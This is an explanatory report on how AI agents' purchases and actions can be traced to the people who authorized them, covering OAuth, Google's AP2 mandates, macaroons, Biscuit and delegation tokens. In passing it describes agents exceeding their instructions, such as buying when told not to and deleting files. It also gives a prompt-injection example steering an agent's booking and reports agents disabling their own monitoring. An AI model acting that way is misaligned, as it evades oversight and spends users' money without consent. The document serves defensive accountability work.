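# Tracing AI agents' actions back to the people who authorized them

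## What it means to trace an agent's action to a person

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions for someone, such as booking travel, sending messages, spending money or changing files. The person or organization it acts for is its principal. Agents often hand part of a job to other agents, called sub-agents, so software from several companies can stand between a request and its effect. Tracing an action means working back from that effect, through every party that handled the request, to the person who allowed it. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the identity company Strata, only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human or a system across all their environments.

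### The Lisbon ticket

In an invented example, Ana tells her assistant agent to book a cheap flight to Lisbon on 12 March. The assistant calls a travel agency's agent, which calls an airline's agent, and Ana receives a non-refundable business-class ticket for €1,140. The example adapts one from *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. In the draft, the traveller wants a refund but cannot tell whether her own agent, the agency's or the airline's made the mistake.

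Suppose every company involved keeps ordinary logs. The airline has a record of a business-class ticket issued in Ana's name, and her card company has a record of an approved charge of €1,140. The agency has the booking request it received and the one it sent, and the assistant's provider has Ana's sentence, which includes the word "cheap". Every entry is correct, but together they are consistent with at least three explanations for the business-class ticket. The assistant may have dropped "cheap" when it wrote to the agency. The agency's agent may have received the word and looked for the cheapest seat in business class. Or the airline's agent may have quoted an economy fare and sold a different one.

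*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives an example of the same problem. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service each have an accurate record, but nothing in those records connects the charge to the task.

### When the agent looks like Ana

A credential is data that a system accepts as evidence of identity or authority, such as a password or the cookie that keeps a browser logged in. If Ana's assistant uses her airline login, the airline's server receives much the same data as it would if Ana logged in herself. Services often log an agent's requests in a way that nobody can distinguish from the user's own, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login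 standards.

This hurts honest customers and the businesses that deal with dishonest ones. If Ana never wanted business class, she cannot show that she didn't pick it herself, and if she did pick it, she can blame her software. Agents that work through a web browser make the problem worse. In *Position: AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) give the example of OpenAI's Operator, which kept the user's login as browser cookies. They call this insecure because it limits the user's ability to withdraw access, control permissions or audit what the agent did.

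Adding the agent's name to each request does little by itself to identify the agent, because anyone can copy the name, as *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) points out. User accounts only separate one user's AI systems from another user's, so if Ana runs two assistants through one account, the account alone won't show which of them bought the ticket.

The opposite problem can occur further along the chain. The travel agency's agent may well connect to the airline through an account that the agency uses for every customer. The airline's log then attributes the request to the agency, and Ana appears only as a passenger name. Programmers call this kind of login a service account. When several agents share one, their actions look alike in the log.

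Organizations commonly let agents act through shared accounts or under a person's identity. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports a survey in which 43% of organizations used shared or generic service accounts for agents, 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity, and 36% gave agents a dedicated identity. In the same survey, 68% could not clearly tell agents' activity from people's, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). Many organizations use several of these methods, so the percentages measure how widespread each method is but are weak evidence of the share of actions it affects.

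Courts have begun to address this question too. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reports a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit that the user, not the AI company Perplexity, accesses a site through an AI agent. Who accesses a site is a separate question from who chose a particular purchase, and Ana's complaint is about the second.

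### Intent, authorization, delegation, execution

Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an auditor has to connect four things. Applied to the ticket, they look like this:

| Link | What it covers | What a record of Ana's case would need |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | What the principal wanted | Her request in her own words, plus any later clarification |
| Authorization | What she permitted | The actions, amounts and dates she approved, and when she approved them |
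| Delegation | Who passed authority to whom | The limits her assistant gave the agency's agent, and those the agency's agent gave the airline's |
| Execution | What happened | The fare sold, the charge and the time |

Ordinary logs typically hold only the last row; Kühlewind and Birkholz give "payment executed" as a typical entry.

The ticket shows why intent should not be confused with authorization. Ana wanted a cheap seat, but she didn't specify a price or cabin or mention refunds. South observes that when a person clicks a button marked with a fare, the click is a clear grant of authority that an auditor can find later. When a person gives an instruction in a sentence instead, the agent has to work out how much authority it grants. Records can capture intent only as far as someone expressed it, so even a flawless trace might leave people arguing about what Ana meant by "cheap".

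Even when an agent has valid access to an account, the user may not have authorized a particular action. Many websites use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing the password. The application receives an access token, a piece of data that it presents to the service. Luitel points out that the user may have approved this access weeks ago. The token still permits a checkout today, even if the user has now told the agent to search and not buy, because that instruction stays with the agent's provider and the retailer receives only the token.

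Delegation is the link that multi-agent systems most often leave out. In an example from an O'Reilly article, whose author is developing a protocol to fill the gap, a finance assistant with access to a customer database asks a second agent to summarize some transactions. The second agent then works on customer records, although no policy gave it access to them. Each call looks acceptable when an auditor examines it alone, and the excess access is visible only when the calls are examined together. The article describes the resulting log as "traceable to a system but not to a decision."

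### Who asked, what they could do, and where it came from

Authentication confirms that a party is who it claims to be. For the ticket, this means checking whether the request came from Ana's assistant and whether the account behind the assistant is hers.

Authorization is permission given by someone entitled to give it. In Ana's case, the question is whether her permission covered a non-refundable business-class fare of €1,140. Knowing the agent's identity with certainty doesn't settle this, because an agent can prove exactly what it is and then do something no human approved.

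Provenance is a record of where something came from and which parties and steps produced it. It shows how "business class" got into the booking. Suppose the agency's agent treated hidden text on a promotional page as an instruction to choose the premium cabin, which security researchers call prompt injection. Every agent in the chain would be authentic, and if Ana had approved "one ticket to Lisbon on 12 March" with no further limits, the purchase would pass an authorization check. Only the provenance would show that the instruction came from the web page. If a thief instead typed the request into Ana's account, the provenance would lead back to her account, and the failure would be one of authentication.

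The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats these matters as distinct in its planning. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper for NIST (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists identification, authorization, delegation and logging, and separately lists the provenance of users' prompts and of the data an agent takes in.

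### Refusing, explaining and blaming

A trace can serve three purposes, and they need different evidence.

To refuse a purchase, someone must check it before the money moves. In the design Luitel sketches, the assistant's provider would turn Ana's request into limits and sign them once she approved. The airline would then compare the proposed sale with those limits at checkout. A limit of €200 would stop a €1,140 ticket regardless of which agent made the mistake. The airline needs only a limit it can trust, not the history of the request. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, similarly distinguish real-time monitoring, which can work without stored logs, from activity logs, which investigators use after an incident.

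Explaining the ticket purchase afterwards requires the whole history: the messages between the agents, the limits at each hand-off, and the fare when quoted and when sold. The IETF draft covers only this use, and blocking an action in progress is out of scope.

Assigning responsibility requires an agreed view of what each party should have done, which no log contains. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and gets an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company running the agent could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld the power to buy, and the airline could have required a human's consent. All four could accept the same complete record and still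 blame one another. Similarly, Luitel notes that Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a system for purchases by agents, can produce evidence of what the user approved but doesn't decide who bears the loss.

### From naming agents to proving their authority

The idea began as a deterrent. Shavit and colleagues proposed giving each running agent a unique identifier, comparable to a business registration, that would name the user behind it. Someone planning a scam would then have to expect to be identified. Because they feared surveillance, they wanted identification to stay optional in many settings, but they thought a bank or another service could require it when the stakes were high. They also expected criminals to forge identifiers.

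In January 2024 Chan and colleagues expanded the proposal into a programme for "visibility", meaning information about who uses agents, and where, why and how. An identifier could connect an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that runs it. An attached "agent card" could list the agent's permissions and goals, and show whether a person or another agent had started it. *IDs for AI Systems* followed in June and focused on individual running copies, because a model's documentation is the same for every copy.

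Even with an identifier, the airline doesn't know what Ana allowed. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) address this gap in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a January preprint that they later reworked into their position paper. They argue that a service dealing with an agent must be able to verify that the agent is an AI, acts for a specific human user, and has the permissions it needs for the action.

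South and colleagues would have Ana issue a digital authorization to one particular agent, cryptographically linked to her own digital identity, and the airline could check it for itself. They argue that if Ana just gave her assistant her card number and told it to stay within a budget, the budget would hold only as long as the model followed the instruction and nobody tricked it, and the airline wouldn't know about the budget. They build on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, a login standard that extends it, because people already use such systems to let a calendar application read their appointments. Permissions would be precise rules about resources. A language model could draft the rules from a plain sentence, and the user would review them before they took effect.

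The position paper lists several objections. The machinery could put people off using agents, give large identity providers even more data about everyone, or fail to scale to many organizations and vendors. The translation from sentences to rules could also go wrong. South and colleagues reply that an imperfect system would improve security immediately and that developers could refine it later. This is persuasive for spending limits, since even a crude cap would have saved Ana most of €1,140. It is less persuasive for translation. If the model turns "cheap" into "any discounted fare" and Ana approves the rule without reading it closely, the airline receives a genuine, verifiable authorization for something she didn't intend. South and colleagues left testing the translation step to future work.

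### The claim that every action leads back to a human

Some versions of the idea are much stronger. Okta, which sells identity software, tells its customers that "every agent action must trace back to an accountable human." This is a reasonable aim for a company's own systems, but whether records can achieve it in general depends on many conditions.

An agent's action can be traced to a person only if there is a human at the start of the chain. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose pseudonymous agent IDs that work somewhat like licence plates, and warn that AI systems without a human principal might run themselves on poorly monitored infrastructure. Even when there is a human principal, nobody may be in a position to attach an identifier, because, as Chan and colleagues note, people can download an agent and run it on their own hardware.

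The record also has to identify that human, but it often identifies only an account. South and colleagues would accept a link to an email address, a stronger digital identity or a user account inside an organization. These give very different assurance about who was at the keyboard. Sometimes an action is traced only to a company. Hadfield and colleagues mention a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face by autonomous agents, which investigators eventually traced to OpenAI. Their own proposal would provide a "responsible legal person", which can be a corporation. Shavit and colleagues likewise count corporations among the "human entities" that should answer for harm.

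Between the two ends, every agent needs an identity separate from its user's, and every hand-off has to leave a record that the next party preserves. The companies' records need a shared reference so that an investigator can link them, and they must be protected against later changes. Ana's chain breaks if even one travel agency forwards requests under its own name. The service at the end also has to cooperate. Kühlewind and Birkholz state that their architecture does not handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude.

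A single company can meet most of these conditions on its own systems, because it controls the accounts, the agents and the logs. Across companies, the necessary records and tools exist but are not connected. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), a proposal for an IETF working group, describes system logs, tracing tools and authorization frameworks that each capture one aspect of an action, with no common way to correlate them. NIST's draft still lists how to bind an agent's actions to human authorization as an open question. Its proposed project would begin with agents inside enterprises and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later, so it would not at first cover a booking like Ana's, which passes through three organizations' agents.

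## Recording what the person authorized

If Ana disputes her €1,140 ticket, an investigator needs a record of what she allowed before judging whether an agent exceeded it. That record could be the sentence she typed, a click on a consent screen or a list of limits. In a company, it could be a policy an administrator wrote long before the trip.

Some of these records carry a digital signature. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key signed exactly this data. The records also differ in who writes them and in what an outsider, such as an airline or a bank, can check later.

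| First record | Who creates it | Who signs it | What an outsider can check later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text prompt | The person writes it and the agent's provider stores it | Usually nobody | The wording, if the outsider trusts the provider's copy |
| Consent click | An application asks, the person clicks and a server notes it | Often the server, on the token it issues | Which broad access the server granted, and when |
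| Structured permission | An application drafts it and the person approves all or part of it | Often the server, on a token that contains the details | Whether an action fits the stated fields |
| Approval of one action | An agent or shop presents a finished order and the person confirms it | The person, the agent's provider or nobody, depending on the system | The item, price and recipient |
| Signed mandate | An agent drafts limits and the person approves them on a separate screen | The person or the agent's provider | Whether the purchase fits the limits, and whether the right agent used them |
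| Standing policy | An organization's administrator | Often nobody | Which rule applied that day, if the organization kept dated versions |

The prompt is the closest of these to what Ana wanted, but the airline can do little with it. A prompt may also include more than text. South describes a user who uploads a scanned invoice with a voice command, and another who forwards a complex email thread with an instruction. A log that contains only "pay this" is of little use without the invoice.

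### Rich Authorization Requests

An ordinary OAuth request specifies access with short labels, such as one for reading a user's profile. These labels cannot express permission to transfer €45 to a particular merchant, an example from *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023). This proposed IETF standard is also called RFC 9396.

"OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests" (RFC 9396) adds a field named `authorization_details`, which holds a list of permissions. Each permission has a type, which determines what other fields it may contain. Many types share fields for actions, kinds of data and the location of the service, and a company can add fields of its own. In the standard's main example, a payment application asks to send €123.50 to "Merchant A" and gives the merchant's account number.

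Suppose Ana's airline defined a type for flight bookings. Her assistant would send a permission request to the airline's authorization server, the program that decides on access. The server has to reject any unknown type or field. If the request is well formed, the server shows it to Ana, who can approve less than the assistant requested or fill in something it left open, such as which account to pay from. The server then issues an access token for what she approved. The booking system gets the details from the token itself or by querying the server about the token, so it can refuse a sale that doesn't match what Ana approved.

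Ana doesn't sign anything in this procedure. A signed token proves that the server granted certain details for her account, but the only evidence that she saw those details and clicked to approve them is whatever records the server kept. The request may also travel through her browser, where she could alter it. If such changes are a concern, Lodderstedt and colleagues require the application to protect the request, for instance by signing it.

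If one permission lists "read" and "write" next to "contacts" and "photos", it covers every combination, including writing to the contacts. An application that only needs to read contacts and write photos therefore has to request two separate permissions. There is also no standard way to compare two requests, because "write" may include "read" in one company's system but not in another's. To tell whether a later request went beyond an earlier one, an investigator has to find out the company's rules.

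Zehavi (2026) adds in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, a draft from Raiffeisen Bank International, that the standard defines no machine-readable way to describe the types. Applications therefore depend on separate agreements, and an assistant that books with fifty airlines might have to handle fifty definitions of a flight booking.

### The mandates of the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed documents called mandates, which the companies involved in a purchase can check for themselves. Google announced AP2 in September 2025. In April 2026, Google released the current version, 0.2, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards. A FIDO working group with chairs from Visa and Mastercard will develop the alliance's own specifications, drawing on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent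 (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what means, and the companies that handle the payment check it. Either mandate can be "closed", meaning it authorizes one exact order, or "open", meaning it contains limits for an order that doesn't exist yet.

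If Ana is present, her assistant finds a flight and the airline signs an order with the price. A "trusted surface", a screen that all parties trust to obtain her consent, then shows her the order and prompts her to authenticate, perhaps with a fingerprint. The protocol forbids a language model in the trusted surface. Once she agrees, the trusted surface signs the closed mandates. AP2 acknowledges that a traditional online checkout could often do the same job.

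The harder case is a purchase in Ana's absence. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out the steps, which would go as follows if her assistant dealt directly with the airline:

1. The assistant turns Ana's request into an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate.
2. The trusted surface shows her both, and she authenticates and approves.
3. The trusted surface signs them. Both contain the assistant's public key, so that no other agent can use them, and the payment mandate contains a digital fingerprint of the checkout mandate, so that nobody can pair it with a different one.
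4. Ana leaves. The assistant finds a flight, and the airline signs an order that states what it will sell and at what price.
5. The assistant writes closed mandates for that order and signs them with its own key.
6. The company that holds Ana's card details, such as a digital wallet, compares the payment with her limits and releases a payment token. The airline compares the order with her limits, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order.
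7. The airline and the processor return signed receipts.

In a dispute, an investigator can put the mandates and receipts together and repeat the checks. The travel agency is missing from these steps because version 0.2 doesn't yet cover one agent handing a mandate to another, and the agency's agent would have to add its own signature.

The signature in step 3 may not be Ana's, because AP2 permits two arrangements. In one, Ana has a digital credential from an issuer that the airline trusts, and she signs with her own key. In the other, the airline trusts the assistant's provider, and the provider signs with its key after she consents on its screen. If Ana later says that she never approved anything, the provider's signature proves only that the provider vouched for her approval. AP2 requires the provider to keep this key inaccessible to the agent, which could otherwise approve its own purchases.

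### Ana's request, encoded twice

Here is Ana's request as a structured permission, in an invented format. The first version keeps her word "cheap".

```json
{
  "type": "flight_booking",
  "destination": "LIS",
  "date": "2027-03-12",
  "fare": "cheap"
}
```

The second version replaces it with limits.

```json
{
  "type": "flight_booking",
  "destination": "LIS",
  "date": "2027-03-12",
  "cabin": "economy",
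  "refundable": true,
  "max_price": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "300.00" }
}
```

Suppose that Ana approved one of these and a program later compares the ticket with it:

| Ticket sold | Approved as "cheap" | Approved as economy, refundable, at most €300 |
|---|---|---|
| Economy to Madrid, €90 | Breach: destination | Breach: destination |
| Business class, non-refundable, €1,140 | No rule to apply | Breach: price, cabin and refundability |
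| Business class, refundable, €280 | No rule to apply | Breach: cabin |
| Economy, non-refundable, €190 | No rule to apply | Breach: refundability |
| Economy, refundable, €295, with the same seat on sale elsewhere for €120 | No rule to apply | No breach |

AP2 requires ordinary, predictable code for all its checks. A language model could flag €1,140 as not cheap, which would be a useful warning to Ana. But it would be a weaker test for releasing money, because its answer might change from one run to the next and the airline could argue for a generous reading.

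AP2's built-in limits cover only part of the second version. They can cap the price, so Ana's wallet would reject a payment of €1,140. Developers have to be careful with the units, because AP2 defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, so €300 is 30000, but one of its own examples gives the figure as 100.50. AP2 has no built-in limit for the cabin, though the assistant could list the product codes of acceptable economy fares if it knew them when Ana signed. AP2 has no built-in limit for her travel date either, because its date limit applies to the payment and not to the flight.

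AP2 version 0.2 has no built-in limit for refundability either. In an earlier version, the mandate for absent buyers had a yes-or-no field for it, next to a plain-language description. Developers can still define a refundability limit if they specify its name, its format and how to test it. An airline that doesn't recognize the limit must treat it as failed, and can then ask for Ana's direct approval. That protects her money, but she has to come back and approve a purchase she had delegated.

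### What a signature proves

The documentation describes AP2 as anchoring trust in "non-repudiable proof of intent", meaning proof that the user cannot plausibly deny later. But under AP2's dispute rules, once all the checks have passed, the mandates count only as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw.

A valid signature shows that someone used a certain key on certain data. To conclude that Ana approved the limits, an investigator must also assume that nobody else could use the key and that the screen displayed the same limits as the signed data. The signature doesn't show whether she understood the limits or wanted the ticket that resulted.

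The assistant drafts the limits, so it is a likely source of error. AP2 does not specify how an agent works out what the user wants. If the assistant misinterprets "cheap" and Ana approves the limits at a glance, the error would pass every later check because it happened before the first signature. When the buyer will be absent, AP2 requires the agent to repeat back its understanding of what to buy and the user to confirm it. This helps less if people don't read what they confirm, and they may stop reading after many requests.

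Defenders of mandates can reply that explicit limits make the gap much less harmful. The protocol's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they rely on limits to cap the damage when an agent chooses badly. A price limit caps Ana's loss even if she gave little attention to the rest of the mandate. This is a good argument about the size of the loss, but much of the gap remains, as vague requests show.

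One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The number of tickets and the price are easy to turn into limits. "Close to the main stage" can become a limit only if the assistant knows the seating plan and lists the acceptable blocks before the sale opens. Another example, from the earlier version, is a request for "some cool red shoes in my size". Version 0.2 could handle it as a list of acceptable shoes. If the user picks the list, they decide which shoes count as cool before anyone signs, but they also have to do much of the shopping themselves.

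This answer is weaker outside shopping. If Ana tells her assistant to deal with her landlord's emails, limits could confine it to one email thread and stop it from sending anything without her approval, but they couldn't distinguish a reply she would be happy with from one that politely accepts a rent increase.

Limits can also lose information. Ana's word "cheap" implied that a lower price was better, but under a €300 maximum, €295 and €120 are equally acceptable. If the assistant pays €295 for the seat that was on sale elsewhere for €120, only Ana's original sentence suggests that anything went wrong. A useful first record therefore contains both her words and the limits the assistant made from them, so that someone can compare them.

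AP2 tends to separate them. To protect privacy, it aims to keep the content of prompts confidential and to give each company only the limits it needs to check. Ana's words would then stay with her assistant's provider, while the airline and the wallet hold the limits. Card companies want to see more of this information. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, the technical body behind the specifications for chip cards, is developing a way for the participants in a card payment to find out what the consumer authorized an agent to do. Ana's bank might then be able to see that the ticket broke a limit. It would be no better able to judge whether the ticket was "cheap", and this information would not settle who bears the loss.

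### Authority that outlives its moment

So far, Ana has approved a single trip and the purchase has followed soon afterwards, but many agents act on permission given weeks or months earlier. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that systems should decide on authorization each time an agent uses a tool, rather than rely on broad trust granted at the start. A record should therefore show that someone gave permission and that it still applied when the agent acted.

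The simplest protection is an expiry time. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task, and the open mandates in its sample shoe purchase last one hour. An hour is too short for someone who wants to buy shoes when the price falls below $100, which might take months. Long tasks can also outlast their access tokens, as South notes, and software then has to renew the tokens. This may happen without the user, so a log should record the date Ana approved the access separately from the date a program last extended it.

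Authorization for a recurring task needs a limit on the number of uses as well as an expiry date. If Ana wants a flight to Lisbon every month, an AP2 payment mandate can allow monthly use, at most twelve times, within a total budget. Someone then has to keep track of earlier purchases, because the twelfth ticket may be within the price limit but push total spending over the budget. The maximum number of uses and the expiry time are both optional, so a mandate that carelessly omits them could permit monthly purchases indefinitely.

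An authorization can remain valid after the person changes their mind. If Ana approves a mandate in the morning and tells her assistant at noon not to book anything yet, the mandate stays valid, just as an access token would. AP2 recommends that shopping agents let users manage their active mandates, but it doesn't specify how users could do so on a separate approval screen. Users must then rely on the agent to cancel a mandate, even though AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. In OAuth, an application's request for a token with fewer permissions doesn't narrow the user's earlier authorization, according to Lodderstedt and colleagues.

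An old remark stored in an agent's memory can look like a current instruction. Perhaps Ana flew business class to a conference last year, and her assistant stored this as a preference. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the record of who holds authority from the record of where information came from, and put memory entries in the second. On that view, the assistant could use the preference to choose between two permitted seats, but not to book a business-class seat that Ana's limits exclude. To check this later, an investigator would need to know which conversation the memory came from and when it took place.

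The person who authorized an agent may leave the organization. If Ben, who works in accounts, sets up an agent to pay a supplier every month and then resigns, the payments still trace back to him. He was entitled to approve them when he set up the agent, but he no longer has authority over the company's money. South recommends managing agents' access through the systems companies already use to create and remove employees' accounts, which could stop Ben's agent on the day he leaves. If the company wants the payments to continue, a current employee should approve them again under their own name. Shared agents are harder to manage. South found no widely used protocol for an agent that serves a group whose members have different permissions. In a shared chat channel, the log would at least have to show who gave each instruction and what that person was allowed to approve.

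Sometimes an agent takes an action nobody asked for. A company might tell an agent to keep its servers running, and one night the agent deletes old files to free up space. An accurate record could show only which policy the agent acted under, who approved that policy, and that a nearly full disk prompted the deletion. If the policy permits deleting temporary files, a reviewer can check whether the deleted files were temporary. "Keep the servers running" gives the reviewer no more to test than "cheap" did. This is a practical risk, as OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had read routine instructions as permission for something else, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. Logging the deletion under the name of whoever last used the agent would mislead an investigator into thinking that person had requested it.

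## Passing authority from one agent to the next

So far, only Ana's assistant has the limits she approved, and the request still has to pass through the agency's agent to the airline's. Before selling anything, the airline needs to know that the request began with Ana, which agents passed it on, and which limits still apply.

### Impersonation and delegation

OAuth's standard way to pass authority from one agent to the next is to exchange one token for another. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define the procedure in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a proposed IETF standard from 2020. A program sends the token it holds to an authorization server and specifies the service it needs to call. The server checks the token and issues a new one for that service.

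If the agency's agent impersonates Ana, the new token identifies only her, so the airline can't tell the agent from Ana. With delegation, the token identifies both, so the airline can see that the agent is acting for her.

An exchange request always includes a subject token, which represents the person, and may include an actor token, which represents the program that will act. The server needs an actor token to issue a delegation token, but even with one, it decides whether to identify both parties. One server's settings can therefore leave an agent out of the record even when every program follows the standard.

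Suppose the airline's authorization server identifies everyone. The agency's agent could then present this token, in which the addresses are invented:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.airline.example",
  "aud": "https://booking.airline.example",
  "exp": 1796490000,
  "sub": "ana@mail.example",
  "scope": "flights.book",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://agent.agency.example",
    "act": {
      "sub": "https://assistant.example"
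    }
  }
}
```

The first `sub` identifies the subject, Ana. The outer `act`, short for "actor", identifies the agency's agent, which is making the request now. The inner `act` identifies Ana's assistant, which passed the request on earlier. A longer chain would have more layers, with the oldest actor in the innermost one.

Jones and colleagues call the earlier actors "informational only". The airline must base its decision on the token's main fields, such as Ana's identity and the scope, and on the current actor. Even if the airline distrusted Ana's assistant, it could not use the inner layer as a reason to refuse the booking. An investigator could still read that layer afterwards.

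This caution makes sense because the inner layers are weak evidence. The authorization server can sign the token as a whole, but the standard doesn't require the assistant or the agency's agent to sign anything about its own step. The layers also contain only identities, not the limits the assistant received or passed on, so nobody can use them to check whether an agent delegated more authority than it had.

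The new token is also only loosely connected to the old one. Jones and colleagues treat each exchange as a one-time event, so cancelling the old token doesn't necessarily cancel the new one. If Ana withdrew her assistant's access at noon, the agency's agent might still hold a working token.

### The narrowing rule

An agent should not be able to pass on more authority than it has. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, an IETF draft that sets out requirements for such systems, wants each hop to convey a subset of the authority of the hop before it. The same principle applies to time. If Sᵢ is the set of actions that hop i permits and tᵢ is the time at which its permission expires, the rule is:

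```
S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Sₙ     and     t₁ ≥ t₂ ≥ … ≥ tₙ
```

Each hop's scope must be a subset of the previous hop's, and its authority must expire no later. Token exchange permits this narrowing but doesn't require it. Reece observes that often only the issuer's own policy enforces it, so the airline has to trust the issuer. The draft instead requires that the airline be able to check, from the authority it receives, that each hop followed the rule.

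Suppose Ana approved a refundable economy ticket for at most €300, and the agents passed on these limits:

| Step | Ticket | Maximum price | Expires | Within the previous limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana to her assistant | Economy, refundable | €300 | 18:00 | Starting point |
| Assistant to the agency's agent | Economy, refundable | €280 | 17:30 | Yes |
| Agency's agent to the airline's agent | Any | €1,200 | 20:00 | No: cabin, refundability, price and expiry |
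| Sale | Business class, non-refundable | €1,140 | – | Yes |

The sale fits the limits that the airline's agent received, so an airline that checked only the last hand-off would approve it. The purchase should have failed one step earlier, when the agency's agent raised the spending limit from €280 to €1,200.

The rule also helps distinguish the three explanations for the ticket. If the assistant dropped Ana's limits, the failure would be in the second row. If the agency's agent searched business class, it would be in the third. If the airline quoted an economy fare and sold a different one, every hand-off would pass, but the sale would break the last set of limits. The rule can't distinguish them if Ana approved only the word "cheap".

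Programs must handle even exact limits carefully. If an agent writes a new list of limits at each hop and omits the price limit, the checker has to treat the omission as a wider scope. The companies must also agree on what the terms mean, as they must with OAuth's detailed permissions.

The rule compares each hand-off only with the one before it, but real delegation can branch and merge, as Surapani and colleagues note. If the assistant gives two agencies a limit of €300 each, both hand-offs obey the rule, but Ana could end up with two tickets and a €600 bill. To prevent this, the assistant could split the budget between the agencies, or someone could keep a running total.

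### Macaroons and Biscuit

A macaroon is a token whose holder can add restrictions but not remove them. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) proposed the design as an improvement on browser cookies, which are easy to steal and carry broad authority. The blog Hacking Distributed (2014) gives the example of a start-up that promises it wants only a user's address book. With a macaroon, the user can restrict the token to the address book before handing it over.

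Macaroons use HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a message and a secret key. Suppose the airline issues a macaroon to Ana's assistant. It chooses a secret key K and an identifier, and computes a first code s₀. Each restriction, called a caveat, then gets its own code, with the previous code as the key:

```
s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)
```

The macaroon contains the identifier, all the caveats and only the latest code. The airline adds Ana's limits as the first caveat and gives the assistant s₁. The assistant adds "at most €280", computes s₂ and passes the macaroon on without s₁. The agency's agent can add a third caveat in the same way, without contacting the airline. It can't remove the second caveat, because that would require s₁, which it can't work out from s₂.

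When the macaroon comes back, the airline recomputes the codes from K. If the last one matches, the airline checks the purchase against every caveat. The agency's agent could add "at most €1,200", but a €1,140 ticket would still fail the earlier caveats. Similarly, according to Madden (2024), when a macaroon carries several OAuth expiry times, the earliest applies.

However, checking a macaroon requires K, and anyone who has K can also issue macaroons. This is not a problem if the airline both issues and checks them. If the assistant's provider issued them, it would have to share its secret key with the airline or answer a query about each booking. Madden also lists the lack of a formal standard as a reason not to use macaroons.

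Biscuit, a later design that borrows from macaroons, uses public-key signatures instead of a shared secret. A Biscuit token is a list of blocks, and the signature on each block covers its content and the public key for the next block:

```
signatureᵢ = Sign(kᵢ, blockᵢ + Pᵢ₊₁)
```

Here k₀ is the issuer's secret key, and Pᵢ₊₁ is the public key that matches the next secret key, kᵢ₊₁. Whoever receives the token also receives that secret key. To add a restriction, the holder signs a new block with that key and includes a fresh public key for the following block. The holder should then destroy the used key. The airline can check the entire list with only the issuer's public key, so the assistant's provider could issue the token without sharing a secret with the airline. The Biscuit specification also has a sealed version of the token, which nobody can restrict further.

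The Eclipse Foundation hosts Biscuit, which has implementations in several programming languages and reached version 6.0.0 in June 2025. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) reports on a system by Prakash that uses a compact token for single hops and Biscuit for longer chains. Verification took 0.049 milliseconds, so computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle. The system also rejected all 600 attempted attacks, though this result covers only the attacks that Prakash tried.

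Both designs leave a gap in tracing because a macaroon's caveat doesn't identify the agent that added it, and Biscuit's temporary keys don't belong to any named agent. So the airline can tell that the purchase breaks Ana's limits, but not which companies handled her request.

### The Human Delegation Provenance protocol

Helixar's *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (2026) takes the opposite approach and records who passed the task on. Helixar, a New Zealand company, submitted it to the IETF as a draft in March 2026. An HDP token has six fields:

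| Field | Contents | Ana's token |
|---|---|---|
| `hdp` | Protocol version | 0.1 |
| `header` | Token and session identifiers, issue and expiry times, and optionally the token it replaces | Expires after 24 hours, the default |
| `principal` | An identifier for the person and its type; optionally a name or proof that the person is human | Her account number |
| `scope` | The task in plain language, the sensitivity of the data, and whether agents may use the network and store data; optionally tools, resources and a maximum number of hops | "Book a cheap flight to Lisbon on 12 March", with at most three hops |
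| `chain` | For each hop, its number, the agent's name and type, the time, the intended action, the hop that led to it and a signature | Entries for the assistant, the agency's agent and the airline's agent |
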